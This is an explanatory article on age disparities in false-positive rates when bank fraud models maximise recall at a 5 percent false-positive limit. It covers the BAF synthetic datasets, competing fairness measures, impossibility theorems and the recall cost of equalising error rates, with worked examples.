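# Fairness between groups when fraud models maximise recall at a 5 percent false-positive rate

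## The screening decision, the 5 percent limit and the data

Account-opening fraud is the use of a stolen or invented identity to open a bank account. Banks that take applications online screen them with machine-learning models, which use the details of each application to estimate how likely it is to be fraudulent. No model separates fraudsters from honest applicants perfectly, so banks also turn away some honest people. Banks commonly limit this harm by requiring the model to catch as much fraud as it can while wrongly flagging no more than 5 percent of legitimate applicants.

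The cap applies to applicants as a whole, so one group can make up more than its share of the 5 percent. In the bank data that researchers have studied most closely, older people make up a far larger share of the 5 percent than of all applicants. Fairness researchers try to measure and explain this imbalance, and to work out how much fraud a bank would have to let through to reduce it.

### From application to refusal

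An online applicant fills in a form, and the bank's systems compute additional data from it. Judging by the column names of a public dataset on Hugging Face, a fraud model's inputs can include how closely the applicant's name resembles the email address, whether the phone numbers are valid, how fast applications have arrived over the past six hours, a credit risk score and the proposed credit limit. The model combines these inputs into one score, and the bank flags any application that scores above a chosen threshold. *Turning the Tables* (Jesus, Pombal and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that refuses flagged applicants and gives the others an account with a credit card.

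Correctly flagging a fraudulent application protects both the bank and the person whose identity the fraudster used. If the bank misses the fraud, the fraudster runs the credit line to its limit or uses the account to receive illicit payments, and the bank absorbs the loss because nobody can trace the person behind the application. That loss does not include the harm to the victim, who may still have to disown the account and correct their credit record even when the bank writes off the debt.

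When a model wrongly flags an application as fraud, the bank refuses an account to someone who applied in good faith. European Union law treats access to a bank account as a basic right, which is one reason researchers regard screening applications as a high-stakes use of machine learning. Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues (2021) add in *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization* that the bank also loses whatever it would have earned from the customer.

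### The error rates on 100,000 applications

Suppose 100,000 applications arrive and 1,000 of them are fraudulent, a fraud rate (or prevalence) of 1 percent. Suppose the model flags half of the fraudulent applications and 5 percent of the legitimate ones. Every application falls into one of four cells.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 500 (true positives) | 500 (false negatives) | 1,000 |
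| Legitimate | 4,950 (false positives) | 94,050 (true negatives) | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,450 | 94,550 | 100,000 |

Recall, also known as the true positive rate (TPR), is the share of fraudulent applications that the model flags, here 500 out of 1,000, or 50 percent. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of legitimate applications that it flags, here 4,950 out of 99,000, or 5 percent. Precision is the share of flagged applications that are fraudulent, here 500 out of 5,450, or 9.2 percent.

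The low precision follows mostly from the rarity of fraud. In general,

precision = (recall × fraud rate) ÷ (recall × fraud rate + FPR × (1 − fraud rate)).

With a fraud rate of 1 percent and an FPR of 5 percent, even a model that caught every fraud would have a precision of only 16.8 percent, because it would also flag 5 percent of the non-fraudsters, who outnumber fraudsters 99 to 1.

A lower threshold flags more applications, which raises both recall and the false-positive rate, and a higher threshold reduces both. The ROC curve plots a model's recall at every possible false-positive rate. Random flagging gives a straight diagonal, since it catches 5 percent of the fraud when it flags 5 percent of the honest applicants. "Recall at 5% FPR" is the height of the curve at a false-positive rate of 5 percent. It is the share of frauds that score above the threshold when exactly 5 percent of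 legitimate applications do. In live use, the bank has to set the threshold on past applications and hope that it gives the same false-positive rate on new ones. Cruz and colleagues imitated this in their 2021 experiments by setting thresholds on one set of data and applying them unchanged to another.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is useless here. The model in the table gets 94,550 of 100,000 decisions right, or 94.55 percent, while a model that flags nobody gets 99 percent right and stops no fraud. In *Fair for a few*, Yalcin, Ozturk and colleagues (2025) trained four standard classifiers on 900,000 synthetic bank applications, of which 9,926 were fraudulent. Three reached 99 percent accuracy with a recall that rounds to zero, and one of those three never predicted fraud. The fourth, a naive Bayes classifier, had the lowest accuracy at 93 percent but was the only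 one that caught a useful amount of fraud, about a third.

### Where the 5 percent comes from

The limit is a business requirement. Pombal, Cruz and colleagues (2022) explain in *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* that wrongly flagged customers get annoyed and leave, and that across a whole bank these departures can cost more than the fraud the model stops. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) gives the same reason and says banks usually require a limit of 5 percent.

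Most of these accounts come from researchers at Feedzai, a company that builds fraud-detection systems for banks, who are well placed to know what their clients ask for. They explain why a limit is needed, but give no calculation that leads to 5 percent rather than 4 or 7, and the limit is not always 5 percent. In 2021, Cruz and colleagues described how the company selects models for clients and gave "maximize recall at 3% FPR" as an example of a requirement. On the 100,000 applications above, a 3 percent limit would mean 2,970 wrongful flags instead of 4,950, but recall would fall by however much the model's ROC curve drops between those two limits.

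The table shows that at the 5 percent limit, a bank refuses 9.9 honest applicants for each fraud it stops. Compared with no screening, this benefits the bank only if preventing one fraud is worth more to it than the business of about ten refused customers. Loosening the limit further usually stops fewer additional frauds for each additional honest applicant refused, because the frauds that are easiest to recognise already have the highest scores. This comparison leaves out the harm to refused applicants, which the bank counts only to the extent that it drives customers away.

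The most important feature of the limit for fairness is that it applies to all legitimate applicants together. *FairGBM* (Cruz, Belém and colleagues, 2022) includes it in the training method as a single constraint that the global false-positive rate must not exceed 0.05. Suppose a fifth of a bank's legitimate applicants are older people. A model that wrongly flags 5 percent of each age group meets the limit. So does a model that wrongly flags 3 percent of the younger applicants and 13 percent of the older ones, since four fifths of 3 plus one fifth of 13 is 5. A bank that looks only at recall will choose the second model if it catches slightly more fraud.

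### One bank's data and its public copy

Much of what researchers know about this problem comes from online applications to one large European consumer bank. Research papers call this private dataset Account Opening Fraud, or AOF, and *FairGBM* describes it most fully. It holds over 500,000 applications, each with 67 features, most of them aggregates such as the number of applications in the last hour. Each application was labelled a few months after the account opened, once the account's activity had shown whether its owner was a fraudster. The monthly share of fraud ranged from 0.85 to 1.5 percent and was higher towards the end. The 2021 paper describes six months of applications, whereas the papers from 2022 onwards describe eight, which Jesus and colleagues date from February to September.

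Researchers split these data by time. Pombal and colleagues trained their models on the first six months and tested them on the last two, while Cruz and colleagues, in *FairGBM*, used the seventh month to choose among models and the eighth to test them. Fraudsters change their methods as they learn what gets through, so a model always has to score applications somewhat different from those it was trained on. A random split would mix later applications into the training data and make the results look better than a bank could expect in practice.

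A bank learns whether an applicant was honest only if it opens the account, so it never finds out about the people it rejects. This is called the selective labels problem, and it could have ruined these data, because nobody can count wrongful refusals among people whose honesty was never tested. But according to Jesus and colleagues, the screening before these data was light. Applicants had to pass legal checks, such as those against money laundering, and meet the card's own conditions of being at least 18 and living in a particular country. Nearly everyone else got an account and, in time, a label. Once a bank uses a model to refuse applicants, its new data will lack labels for the people the model rejects.

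Outsiders cannot examine AOF. *Fairness-Aware Data Valuation for Supervised Learning* (2023), which also uses it, gives no further details, citing client privacy, and refers readers to a public substitute, the Bank Account Fraud (BAF) suite, which Jesus and colleagues released in 2022. BAF consists of six synthetic datasets of one million applications each: a base dataset that imitates the original and five variants with deliberately altered biases. Researchers can use the suite to compare groups of applicants by age, income or employment status.

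| | Original bank data | Base BAF dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | over 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Months covered | 8 | 8 |
| Share of applicants over 50 | about 20% | 23% |
| Fraud rate, applicants aged 50 or under | about 1% | 0.9% |
| Fraud rate, applicants over 50 | about 2% | 1.8% |
| Recall at 5% FPR reported by Jesus and colleagues | 75.4% | about 55% |

In both columns, applications in an older person's name are about twice as likely to be fraudulent as the rest. Jesus and colleagues suggest that fraudsters prefer to impersonate older people because banks give older customers larger credit lines.

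"Older applicants" in one study can be a much smaller and more fraud-prone group than in another. Yalcin and colleagues also used the base dataset and also describe their older group as people aged 50 and over, but that group makes up only 4.3 percent of their training rows, compared with 23 percent in the table, and its fraud rate is 3.5 percent rather than 1.8 percent. BAF stores age in broad bands, so one likely explanation is that the studies put the band around 50 in different groups.

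### How the synthetic data came about, and what they lost

Jesus and colleagues first reduced the number of features in the data. They trained 200 versions of LightGBM, a widely used method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, and took the 30 most important features from each of the five best. That gave 43 distinct features, which they reduced by hand to 30. They then added random noise to the values and grouped age and income into categories, so that the next stage never had access to a real applicant's exact details. At the noise level they chose, recall on the noisy test data was 70 percent, about five points lower than without noise.

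The next stage was a CTGAN, a generative adversarial network adapted to tables. One neural network generates rows, a second classifies rows as real or generated, and training improves the first until the second can no longer tell generated rows from real ones. The researchers trained 70 of these generators with different settings. Twenty could not produce a sample with the right number of applications and frauds in each month. The researchers drew 2.5 million rows from each of the others, cut each set to one million so that the monthly totals matched the bank's, and kept the generator whose data gave the highest recall when a model was trained and tested on it. Finally, they removed any row identical to a real application.

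As a result, fraud is less distinct and harder to detect in the synthetic data than in the real data. The clearest sign is the 20-point drop in recall in the table. A model trained on the synthetic data still caught about 63 percent of the fraud in the real test months, so much of the pattern survived. In the reverse test, models trained on the real data caught only 37 to 44 percent of the synthetic fraud. The two features most strongly correlated with fraud in the bank's data, at about 0.09 each, had correlations of only 0.05 and 0.04 in the synthetic data. Recall on BAF is therefore useful for comparing methods on BAF, but it is a poor guide to how much fraud a bank would catch.

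The synthetic data also lost information about time and the links between applications. The generator could not model sequence, so the researchers gave it a column for the month, and the rows within a month have no order. Later work suggests that this kind of loss is hard to avoid. Sajja (2026), in *Synthetic Tabular Generators Fail to Preserve Behavioral Fraud Patterns*, tested CTGAN and three other generators on card and online-account fraud. Each score was the distance between the generator's output and the real data, divided by the distance between two random halves of the real data, so a perfect generator would score 1. The four generators scored between 24 and 39 on the timing of transactions, their bursts and the rates at which they trigger standard fraud rules. CTGAN scored almost 100 on the pattern of accounts that share devices or internet addresses, and Sajja proves that no generator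 that draws each row independently can reproduce that pattern.

Sajja did not test BAF, where the damage is probably smaller for models that judge one application at a time. Each row in BAF already has columns for the recent pace of applications, so a model can still learn from that pace. But nobody can link BAF's rows to find a ring of fraudsters. Jesus and colleagues warn against using models trained on the suite to screen real applicants.

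### The disparity in 2022

Jesus and colleagues trained 100 LightGBM models with different settings on the base dataset to see what an ordinary development process would produce. They used the first six months of data for training and the last two for testing. The models were fairness-blind, meaning that nothing in their training or selection rewarded equal treatment. For each model, they set the threshold to give a 5 percent overall false-positive rate, measured recall, and divided the lower of the two age groups' false-positive rates by the higher. This FPR ratio is 1 when honest people in both groups are equally likely to be refused.

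In the models with the highest recall, the ratio of the two age groups' false-positive rates was around 0.3. These models met the 5 percent limit exactly, but they flagged legitimate applicants over 50 more than three times as often as those aged 50 or under.

This gap was already present in the bank's real applications, though the synthetic copy may exaggerate it a little. In the 2021 experiments by Cruz and colleagues, three standard methods of tuning a model for recall alone reached about 68 percent recall on the real applications, with FPR ratios between 0.34 and 0.45. Ordinary LightGBM models in *FairGBM*, chosen almost entirely for recall, reached 67 percent with a ratio of 0.36. In those models, honest older applicants were between two and three times as likely to face refusal as younger ones.

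A more recent result on the base dataset shows a larger gap on a slightly different measure. The naive Bayes classifier that Yalcin and colleagues trained in 2025 flagged applications from the older group almost 16 times as often as those from the younger group. That figure includes correct flags, and it uses the narrower older group, which has the higher fraud rate. But that group's fraud rate is only about 3.5 times the younger group's, and because the classifier's precision was 5 percent, nearly all of its flags fell on honest people.

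## Choosing which error rate to make equal

The age gap in the bank data is in false-positive rates, but a bank could compare groups in other ways. The philosopher Brian Hedden listed eleven statistical measures of fairness in 2021, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*. Five measures matter most in fraud screening. When fraud is more common in one group than in another, no realistic model can satisfy all five, so a bank has to choose among them.

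### Five measures

In these formulas the vertical bar means "given that", so P(flag | legitimate, older) is the probability that the model flags an application given that it is legitimate and in an older person's name.

- Predictive equality: P(flag | legitimate, older) = P(flag | legitimate, younger). The groups have the same false-positive rate, so honest applicants run the same risk of refusal in both.
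- Equal opportunity: P(flag | fraud, older) = P(flag | fraud, younger). The groups have the same recall, so the bank is as likely to stop a fraudster who uses an older person's identity as one who uses a younger person's.
- Equalised odds: predictive equality and equal opportunity together.
- Demographic parity: P(flag | older) = P(flag | younger). The model flags the same share of each group's applications, whether or not the flags are right. This protects each group's access to accounts, but ignores how much fraud each group's applications contain.
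- Equal precision, or predictive parity: P(fraud | flag, older) = P(fraud | flag, younger). A flag is equally good evidence of fraud in both groups, so staff who review flags have no reason to trust them less for one group.

Sources define these terms differently. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) defines equal opportunity as equal false-negative rates, which is the same as equal recall because the false-negative rate is 1 minus recall. But *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) uses the name for equal false-positive rates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the false-positive rate as a share of all flags, but that share is the false discovery rate, or 1 minus precision. For the 100,000 applications in the previous section, the false-positive rate is 5 percent and the false discovery rate is 91 percent.

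*Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (Ruf and Detyniecki, 2021) uses an invented example to show how far the measures can diverge on the same decisions. An insurer's model flags claims for investigation, and a third of men's claims and a third of women's claims are fraudulent.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 42 | 21 |
| Fraudulent claims, of which flagged | 14, of which 7 | 7, of which 2 |
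| Legitimate claims, of which flagged | 28, of which 6 | 14, of which 6 |
| False-positive rate | 21% | 43% |
| Recall | 50% | 29% |
| Share of all claims flagged | 31% | 38% |
| Precision | 54% | 25% |

An auditor who checked only demographic parity would find a modest gap, although an honest woman is twice as likely as an honest man to face an investigation. The fraud rates are equal, so they cannot explain the difference. The model is worse at judging women's claims, flagging more of the honest ones and missing more of the fraudulent ones.

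### Wrongful refusals and stolen identities

A wrongful flag penalises an innocent person. Pombal and colleagues chose predictive equality as their main measure because it ensures that no group disproportionately loses access to banking. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes a Dutch system for detecting childcare-benefit fraud that disproportionately targeted low-income families and minorities. Its false accusations had devastating financial consequences.

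A bank might reply that it cares more about whether its flags are equally reliable across groups. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that precision mainly bears on what to believe, while the consequences of errors decide what to do. In her example, a doctor treats a baby for rabies after a bat got into the house. The doctor thinks an infection very unlikely, but an untreated one would be fatal. Likewise, at a precision of 9 percent, the bank refuses people who are probably honest because it considers a missed fraud much more costly than a refusal. Since the bank already bases its decisions on the consequences of errors, it is fair to ask which group bears them. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) similarly suggests that precision tends to matter more to the decision-maker, while error rates may matter more to applicants.

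The case for equal recall in identity fraud is that low recall in a group leaves its members' identities less protected. The age on a fraudulent application is that of the claimed identity, and the bank usually doesn't know the fraudster's age. If the model catches 60 percent of the fraud in younger people's names and 40 percent in older people's, fraudsters will succeed more often with identities stolen from older people. In most other uses of risk scores, such as bail decisions, a missed case benefits the person scored.

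This argument has two limits. When fraudsters invent an identity, no member of the group is the victim. Equal recall can also leave more victims in one group than in the other. If fraud is twice as common in older people's names as in younger people's, and the model catches the same share in both groups, twice as many frauds per application still get through in the older group.

The two kinds of harm can also fall on different groups. When Pombal and colleagues gave one artificial group a higher fraud rate, their models wrongly flagged more of its honest applicants but missed less of its fraud. A bank that refuses flagged applicants outright has good reason to put predictive equality first, because wrongly refused applicants bear the harm, while the bank absorbs the losses from missed fraud. It should still report recall for each group. If a flag led only to a phone call, the case for this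 priority would be much weaker.

### Why precision cannot be equal too

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived an identity that relates the error rates to each other. She was studying COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica had found that it wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants, and its makers had replied that its precision was equal for both groups.

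The derivation takes a few lines and starts from the precision formula in the previous section. In a group with a fraud rate of p, the number of wrongful flags for each correct one is

(1 − p) × FPR ÷ (p × recall).

By the definition of precision, the same number is (1 − precision) ÷ precision. Setting the two equal and solving for the false-positive rate gives

FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × recall.

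This holds within any group for any model that flags some fraud. If two groups have different fraud rates, the first factor differs between them, so at least one of the other quantities must differ too.

A model with a false-positive rate of 5 percent and a recall of 48 percent in both groups would achieve equalised odds on the base BAF dataset, where the groups' fraud rates are 0.9 and 1.8 percent.

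| Per 100,000 applications in each group | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 900 | 1,800 |
| Frauds flagged | 432 | 864 |
| Legitimate applications flagged | 4,955 | 4,910 |
| Precision | 8.0% | 15.0% |
| Honest applicants refused per fraud stopped | 11.5 | 5.7 |

If the bank required equal precision and equal recall instead, the older group's false-positive rate would have to be 2.02 times the younger group's, a younger-to-older ratio of about 0.5. If it required equal precision and equal false-positive rates, recall in the older group would have to be half that in the younger group. This is a strong argument against equal precision as a goal in this setting, because the bank would give the least protection to the people whose identities fraudsters target most.

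The identity also helps explain the ratio of about 0.3 that Jesus and colleagues found in the models with the highest recall. If precision and recall were the same in both groups, the difference in fraud rates alone would produce a ratio of about 0.5. The rest of the gap must come from higher recall in the older group, lower precision in that group, or both.

The model in the table also falls slightly short of demographic parity, since it flags 5.4 percent of younger applications and 5.8 percent of older ones. The gap is small because nearly all the applicants it flags are honest. At this false-positive limit, demographic parity and predictive equality therefore require almost the same thing.

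Chouldechova's impossibility result follows from the identity. When fraud rates differ between groups, a model with equal precision cannot also have equal false-positive rates and equal recall, except in extreme cases such as a model that never flags an honest applicant. The result does not rule out equalised odds, as the table shows.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores before they are converted to yes-or-no flags. They set three conditions. Scores must be calibrated within each group, so that, for example, 10 percent of the applications with a score of 0.10 are fraudulent. The average score of legitimate applications must be the same in both groups, and so must the average score of fraudulent ones. All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal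 fraud rates.

To prove this, suppose scores are calibrated, so a group's average score equals its fraud rate p. Suppose also that legitimate applications have the same average score, x, in both groups, and that fraudulent ones have the same average score, y. Then (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × (1 − y). If the two groups have different fraud rates, this equation can hold in both only if y is 1 and x is 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a model can nearly meet all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' fraud rates are nearly equal.

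### The 2026 accounting identity

Since no model can close every gap, a bank may want to know how large the gaps must be in total. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, published an answer in January 2026. For a score that is calibrated over all applicants together, they proved that

miscalibration between groups + imbalance between groups = mean squared error × (older share of fraud − older share of legitimate applications).

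Imbalance is the gap in average scores between groups, measured separately among legitimate and fraudulent applications. Each gap has a weight, which is larger where there are many applications and where the two groups are well mixed. The paper calls the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget". If every gap is zero, the budget must also be zero, which gives the result of Kleinberg and colleagues as a special case.

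A version for yes-or-no flags holds for any model. Its left-hand side combines the gaps between groups in precision, the fraud rate among accepted applications, recall and the false-positive rate. In the equalised-odds example, if older people make up 23 percent of applicants, they account for 37.4 percent of the fraud and 22.8 percent of the legitimate applications. The mean squared error is 0.0105, so the budget is about 0.0015. Recall and false-positive rates are equal across the groups, so the other two gaps make up the whole budget. Precision is 15 percent for older applicants and 8 percent for younger ones, and fraud makes up 0.99 percent of accepted applications from older people and 0.49 percent of those from younger people.

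Elzayn and Goldin tested the identity on COMPAS and three other standard datasets. As they gave their models more features, both errors and total unfairness fell, as predicted. Fairness methods from two popular software packages mostly reduced one gap by widening another, and those that made the model less accurate also increased total unfairness. They conclude that accuracy and fairness increase together in yes-or-no prediction.

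For fraud screening, that conclusion is true but not very helpful. A model that flags nobody has a mean squared error of 0.0109 on these numbers, so going from no screening to 48 percent recall shrinks the budget by only 4 percent. The weights are also a poor guide to harm. A one-point gap in false-positive rates counts about 67 times as much as a one-point gap in recall, mainly because legitimate applications are much more common. Gaps in opposite directions also cancel out. Elzayn and Goldin say that the identity is descriptive and does not settle which gaps are acceptable.

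### The objection from risk distributions

Corbett-Davies and Goel reject equal error rates as a definition of fairness. They start from each person's true risk, the probability of the outcome given everything the decision-maker can observe. If stopping a fraud is worth 20 times what a refusal costs, the bank should refuse anyone whose risk exceeds 5 percent. If the costs are the same for everyone, this threshold is best for all groups and treats equally risky people equally.

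Yet using one threshold for all groups usually produces different false-positive rates. Suppose there are 10,000 younger and 10,000 older applicants, and each applicant's risk of fraud is either 0.5 or 10 percent. If 400 younger and 1,400 older applicants have the higher risk, the expected fraud rates are 0.88 and 1.83 percent, close to those in BAF. The bank refuses all the higher-risk applicants, including 360 honest younger people and 1,260 honest older ones. The false-positive rates are therefore 3.6 and 12.8 percent, a ratio of 0.28. These rates are about as unequal as those of the models in the 2022 experiments, even though the risk estimates here are perfect and the bank applies the same standard to everyone.

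Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. The treatment of applicants close to the threshold shows whether the bank applies one standard, but the false-positive rate averages over everyone above the threshold, so it depends on how risk is distributed within each group. Long (2020) explains in *Fairness in machine learning* that, to equalise false-positive rates, the decision-maker must set a lower threshold for the group with the lower base rate. The bank would then refuse some younger applicants while accepting older ones who are equally or more likely to be fraudsters.

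In the COMPAS data, Corbett-Davies and Goel found that equalising false-positive rates would require replacing a single threshold of 25 percent with thresholds of 17 and 31 percent. (Their text assigns the higher threshold to white defendants, but their argument only works if it is assigned to black defendants, who had the higher rearrest rate.) They also show that a group's false-positive rate can fall for bad reasons. When they blurred the scores of black defendants, the rates became equal only once those scores were barely better than random. A bank could also lower the rate for its older applicants by advertising to very safe older customers, without accepting anyone it now refuses.

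Some experiments support the worry about side effects. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) reports that, on one dataset, a constraint meant to equalise false discovery rates instead raised them for both groups. But the 5 percent limit rules out the crudest way of levelling down, which is to wrongly flag more younger people while leaving the rate for older people unchanged. If a bank at the limit starts with rates of 3 and 13 percent, as in the example in the previous section, equality means 5 percent for each group. Wrongful refusals then fall among older people and rise among younger people, and the total stays the same, but the bank loses some recall.

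There are several objections to the idea that one threshold is enough. Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves accept that different thresholds may be justified if errors harm some people more than others. They also show that calibrated scores can be discriminatory. For example, a lender that judges applicants only by neighbourhood can have calibrated scores and still refuse creditworthy people whom it would have accepted with better information. A fraud model may likewise wrongly flag honest older applicants if its features separate honest and fraudulent applications less well in that group. Defending a single threshold therefore requires evidence that the scores use the available information well for each group.

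The 5 percent limit also weakens the argument about welfare. Corbett-Davies and Goel assume that the threshold is set where costs equal benefits. A bank that instead sets its threshold to wrongly flag 5 percent of legitimate applicants can still claim to apply one standard, but it can't claim that the standard maximises everyone's welfare, because it has not shown that this threshold is best for anyone.

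Philosophers disagree about what equal treatment means. Hedden holds that calibration within groups is the only statistical measure that fairness requires. He imagines people who each carry a coin with a known bias, and argues that predictions based on the coins are fair even when they violate the other measures. A reply published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute points out that these predictions use only data about the person concerned, whereas most machine-learning predictions about a person rely on data about others. This matters in identity fraud because, if fraudsters do prefer older identities, an honest older applicant comes under more suspicion because of what strangers did. It seems wrong to call that applicant a "risky person", even if the application is more likely to be fraudulent.

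Hellman proposes comparing the number of false positives for each false negative, and treats a difference between groups as a sign of unfairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar view from Babic and Johnson King, who see such a difference as initial evidence that the decision-maker cares less about one group. In the single-threshold example, the bank wrongly refuses 7.5 people for each fraud it misses in the younger group and 29 in the older group, so older applicants fare much worse on this test. The earlier example with equalised odds also shows a difference, but in the opposite direction, with 10.6 for younger applicants and 5.2 for older ones.

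The objection is right that a gap in false-positive rates cannot by itself prove that a bank holds older people to a stricter standard, but the gap may still be harmful. Predictive equality is best understood as a decision about how to share out wrongful refusals, and a bank can have good reasons to share them more evenly even when its risk estimates are accurate.

### Ratios, differences and the 80 percent rule

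A bank that chooses predictive equality still has to decide how to report the gap between groups' false-positive rates (FPRs). Most studies of these data report the FPR ratio, which is the lower rate divided by the higher. If the overall rate is 5 percent and older people are 23 percent of applicants, a ratio of 0.3 means rates of about 3.3 percent for younger applicants and 10.9 percent for older ones, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. At an overall limit of 1 percent, the same ratio would mean a difference of 1.5 points. The difference is a better measure of how many extra people the bank refuses, while the ratio is a better measure of how unevenly wrongful refusals fall on the two groups. The ratio doesn't show which group has the higher rate, so reports should give both rates as well.

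Another weakness of ratios is that they change when the favourable and unfavourable outcomes are swapped, as Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) note in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*. In the example above, the bank accepts 96.7 percent of honest younger applicants and 89.1 percent of honest older ones. The ratio of those rates is 0.92, which looks almost fair, but the ratio of the refusal rates is 0.3. The difference between the groups is 7.6 percentage points either way.

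The usual benchmark for ratios is the 80 percent, or four-fifths, rule. It comes from American employment regulation, where officials check whether any group's hiring rate is below four fifths of the highest group's. Pombal and colleagues apply the rule to error rates and treat a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 as fair. They plot ratios on a logarithmic scale, so a rate double the other group's appears as far from equality as a rate half the other group's.

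According to Watkins and colleagues, failing this benchmark, with a ratio below 0.8, is neither necessary nor sufficient for an American court to find unlawful disparate impact. Courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance, and even if a gap is significant, the defendant can still argue that the practice is necessary for its business. Passing also does not rule out gaps within the groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, in its 2016 version, warns that equal error rates overall can conceal unequal ones in finer categories, such as defendants with similar criminal records. A bank could likewise have equal error rates by age overall and still wrongly refuse older people on low incomes far more often than younger people with similar incomes.

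The rule is also much weaker in its original form, which compares rates of favourable outcomes. If older people make up 23 percent of applicants, the bank could keep to the 5 percent limit, wrongly flag only older people, and still accept about 78 percent of honest older applicants. It would accept all honest younger applicants, so the ratio would be 0.78, only just below the 0.8 threshold.

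## What one shared false-positive limit does to two groups

The 5 percent limit does not determine how wrongful refusals are split between older and younger people, but maximising recall does. A bank achieves the highest recall by refusing everyone whose probability of fraud exceeds a single threshold, which usually means more wrongful refusals in the group with more fraud. Equalising error rates lowers recall, and the loss may be about one percentage point or more than fifteen, depending on which rate the bank equalises and why the groups differ.

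### The best rule under a shared limit

Let x stand for everything the bank knows about an application, including the applicant's age. Let f(x) be the share of fraudulent applications that have those details, and g(x) the share of legitimate applications that have them. A rule is a list of the values of x that the bank flags. Its recall is the sum of f(x) over the list, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the sum of g(x) over the same list.

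A Lagrange multiplier, λ, turns the limit into a price. Instead of maximising recall subject to an FPR of 0.05, the bank maximises

recall − λ × (FPR − 0.05).

Apart from a constant, this is the sum of f(x) − λg(x) over the flagged applications. Each application adds to it separately, so the best list contains every x for which f(x) ÷ g(x) is greater than λ. The bank then sets λ so that the FPR is exactly 5 percent. No other rule can have higher recall without more false positives, because it would then have a higher value of recall − λ × FPR than the list that maximises it.

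This result is the Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933), which gives the most powerful test for a given rate of false alarms. Particle physicists use it to pick out rare signals, and *QCD Masterclass Lectures on Jet Physics and Machine Learning* (2024) gives much the same proof. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) uses the lemma to show that varying λ traces out the best possible ROC curve. The slope of that curve is λ, the recall gained for each extra point of FPR.

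To get from the ratio to a probability, multiply it by the overall odds of fraud. If π is the overall fraud rate, Bayes' rule gives

odds of fraud given x = [π ÷ (1 − π)] × f(x) ÷ g(x).

A cutoff on the ratio is therefore the same cutoff on the probability of fraud for every applicant. Age still matters, because it is part of x. If two applications are alike in everything else and fraud is twice as common in older people's names, the older person's application has about twice the odds of being fraudulent. Weaker evidence is then enough to get an older person refused, and among honest people, weak evidence of fraud is more common than strong evidence.

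The lemma assumes the bank knows the true probabilities. A trained model only estimates them, and if its estimates are too high for one group, correcting them could both reduce the gap and raise recall. The losses below are for a bank whose estimates are already right.

### When fraud is more common in one group

Suppose a model combines every feature except age into one score. Scores for legitimate applications are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Scores for fraudulent applications are also normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, but their mean is higher, at d. A larger d means better separability, so the features distinguish fraudulent from legitimate applications more reliably.

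In the first example, the groups are those of the base BAF dataset: 77 percent of applicants are younger, with a fraud rate of 0.9 percent, and 23 percent are older, with a fraud rate of 1.8 percent. The distance d is 1.6 in both. In a group with fraud rate p, the odds that an application with score s is fraudulent are

[p ÷ (1 − p)] × exp(d × s − d² ÷ 2).

The first factor is 2.02 times as large for older applicants, so they reach any given odds of fraud at a score 0.44 lower (ln(2.02) ÷ 1.6). For a total FPR of 5 percent, the cutoffs must be 1.78 for younger applicants and 1.34 for older ones. Both correspond to a 4.1 percent probability of fraud.

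| Rule, at a total FPR of 5% | FPR, younger | FPR, older | Recall, younger | Recall, older | Total recall | Cost in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One probability threshold | 3.8% | 9.1% | 43.0% | 60.4% | 49.5% | – |
| Equal precision | 3.4% | 10.6% | 40.9% | 63.7% | 49.4% | 0.1 |
| Equal FPR, equal recall or both | 5.0% | 5.0% | 48.2% | 48.2% | 48.2% | 1.3 |
| Demographic parity | 5.1% | 4.7% | 48.5% | 47.1% | 48.0% | 1.5 |

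The best rule refuses honest older applicants 2.4 times as often as honest younger ones (an FPR ratio of 0.42). It also protects older people's identities better, because it catches 60 percent of the fraud committed in their names.

The model separates fraud from legitimate applications equally well in both groups, so equal FPRs also produce equal recall. The bank achieves equalised odds, but overall recall falls by 1.3 points. Per 100,000 applications, 920 wrongful refusals shift from older to younger people, and about 15 more frauds get through. The bank could avoid this loss of recall by raising the FPR limit to 5.35 percent for both groups, but that would add about 350 wrongful refusals.

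Equalising precision barely reduces overall performance, but it widens the age gap in wrongful refusals. Under a single threshold, flags are slightly more reliable for older applicants, with a precision of 10.9 percent against 9.3 percent for younger ones. To equalise the two, the bank has to flag more older applicants on weaker evidence.

To equalise false-positive rates, the bank would refuse younger applicants above a 3.4 percent probability of fraud and older ones above 6.6 percent. Among applicants right at these thresholds, it would turn away about 28 honest younger people for each fraud it stops, but only about 14 honest older people. In effect, the bank would be treating the wrongful refusal of an older person as twice as bad as that of a younger person.

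The 1.3 points can also be read as the value of using age as evidence. If the bank ignored age and used one cutoff on the score, it would wrongly flag 5 percent of the legitimate applicants in each group even without a fairness constraint. Real models rarely work this way, because other details of an application can reveal the applicant's age.

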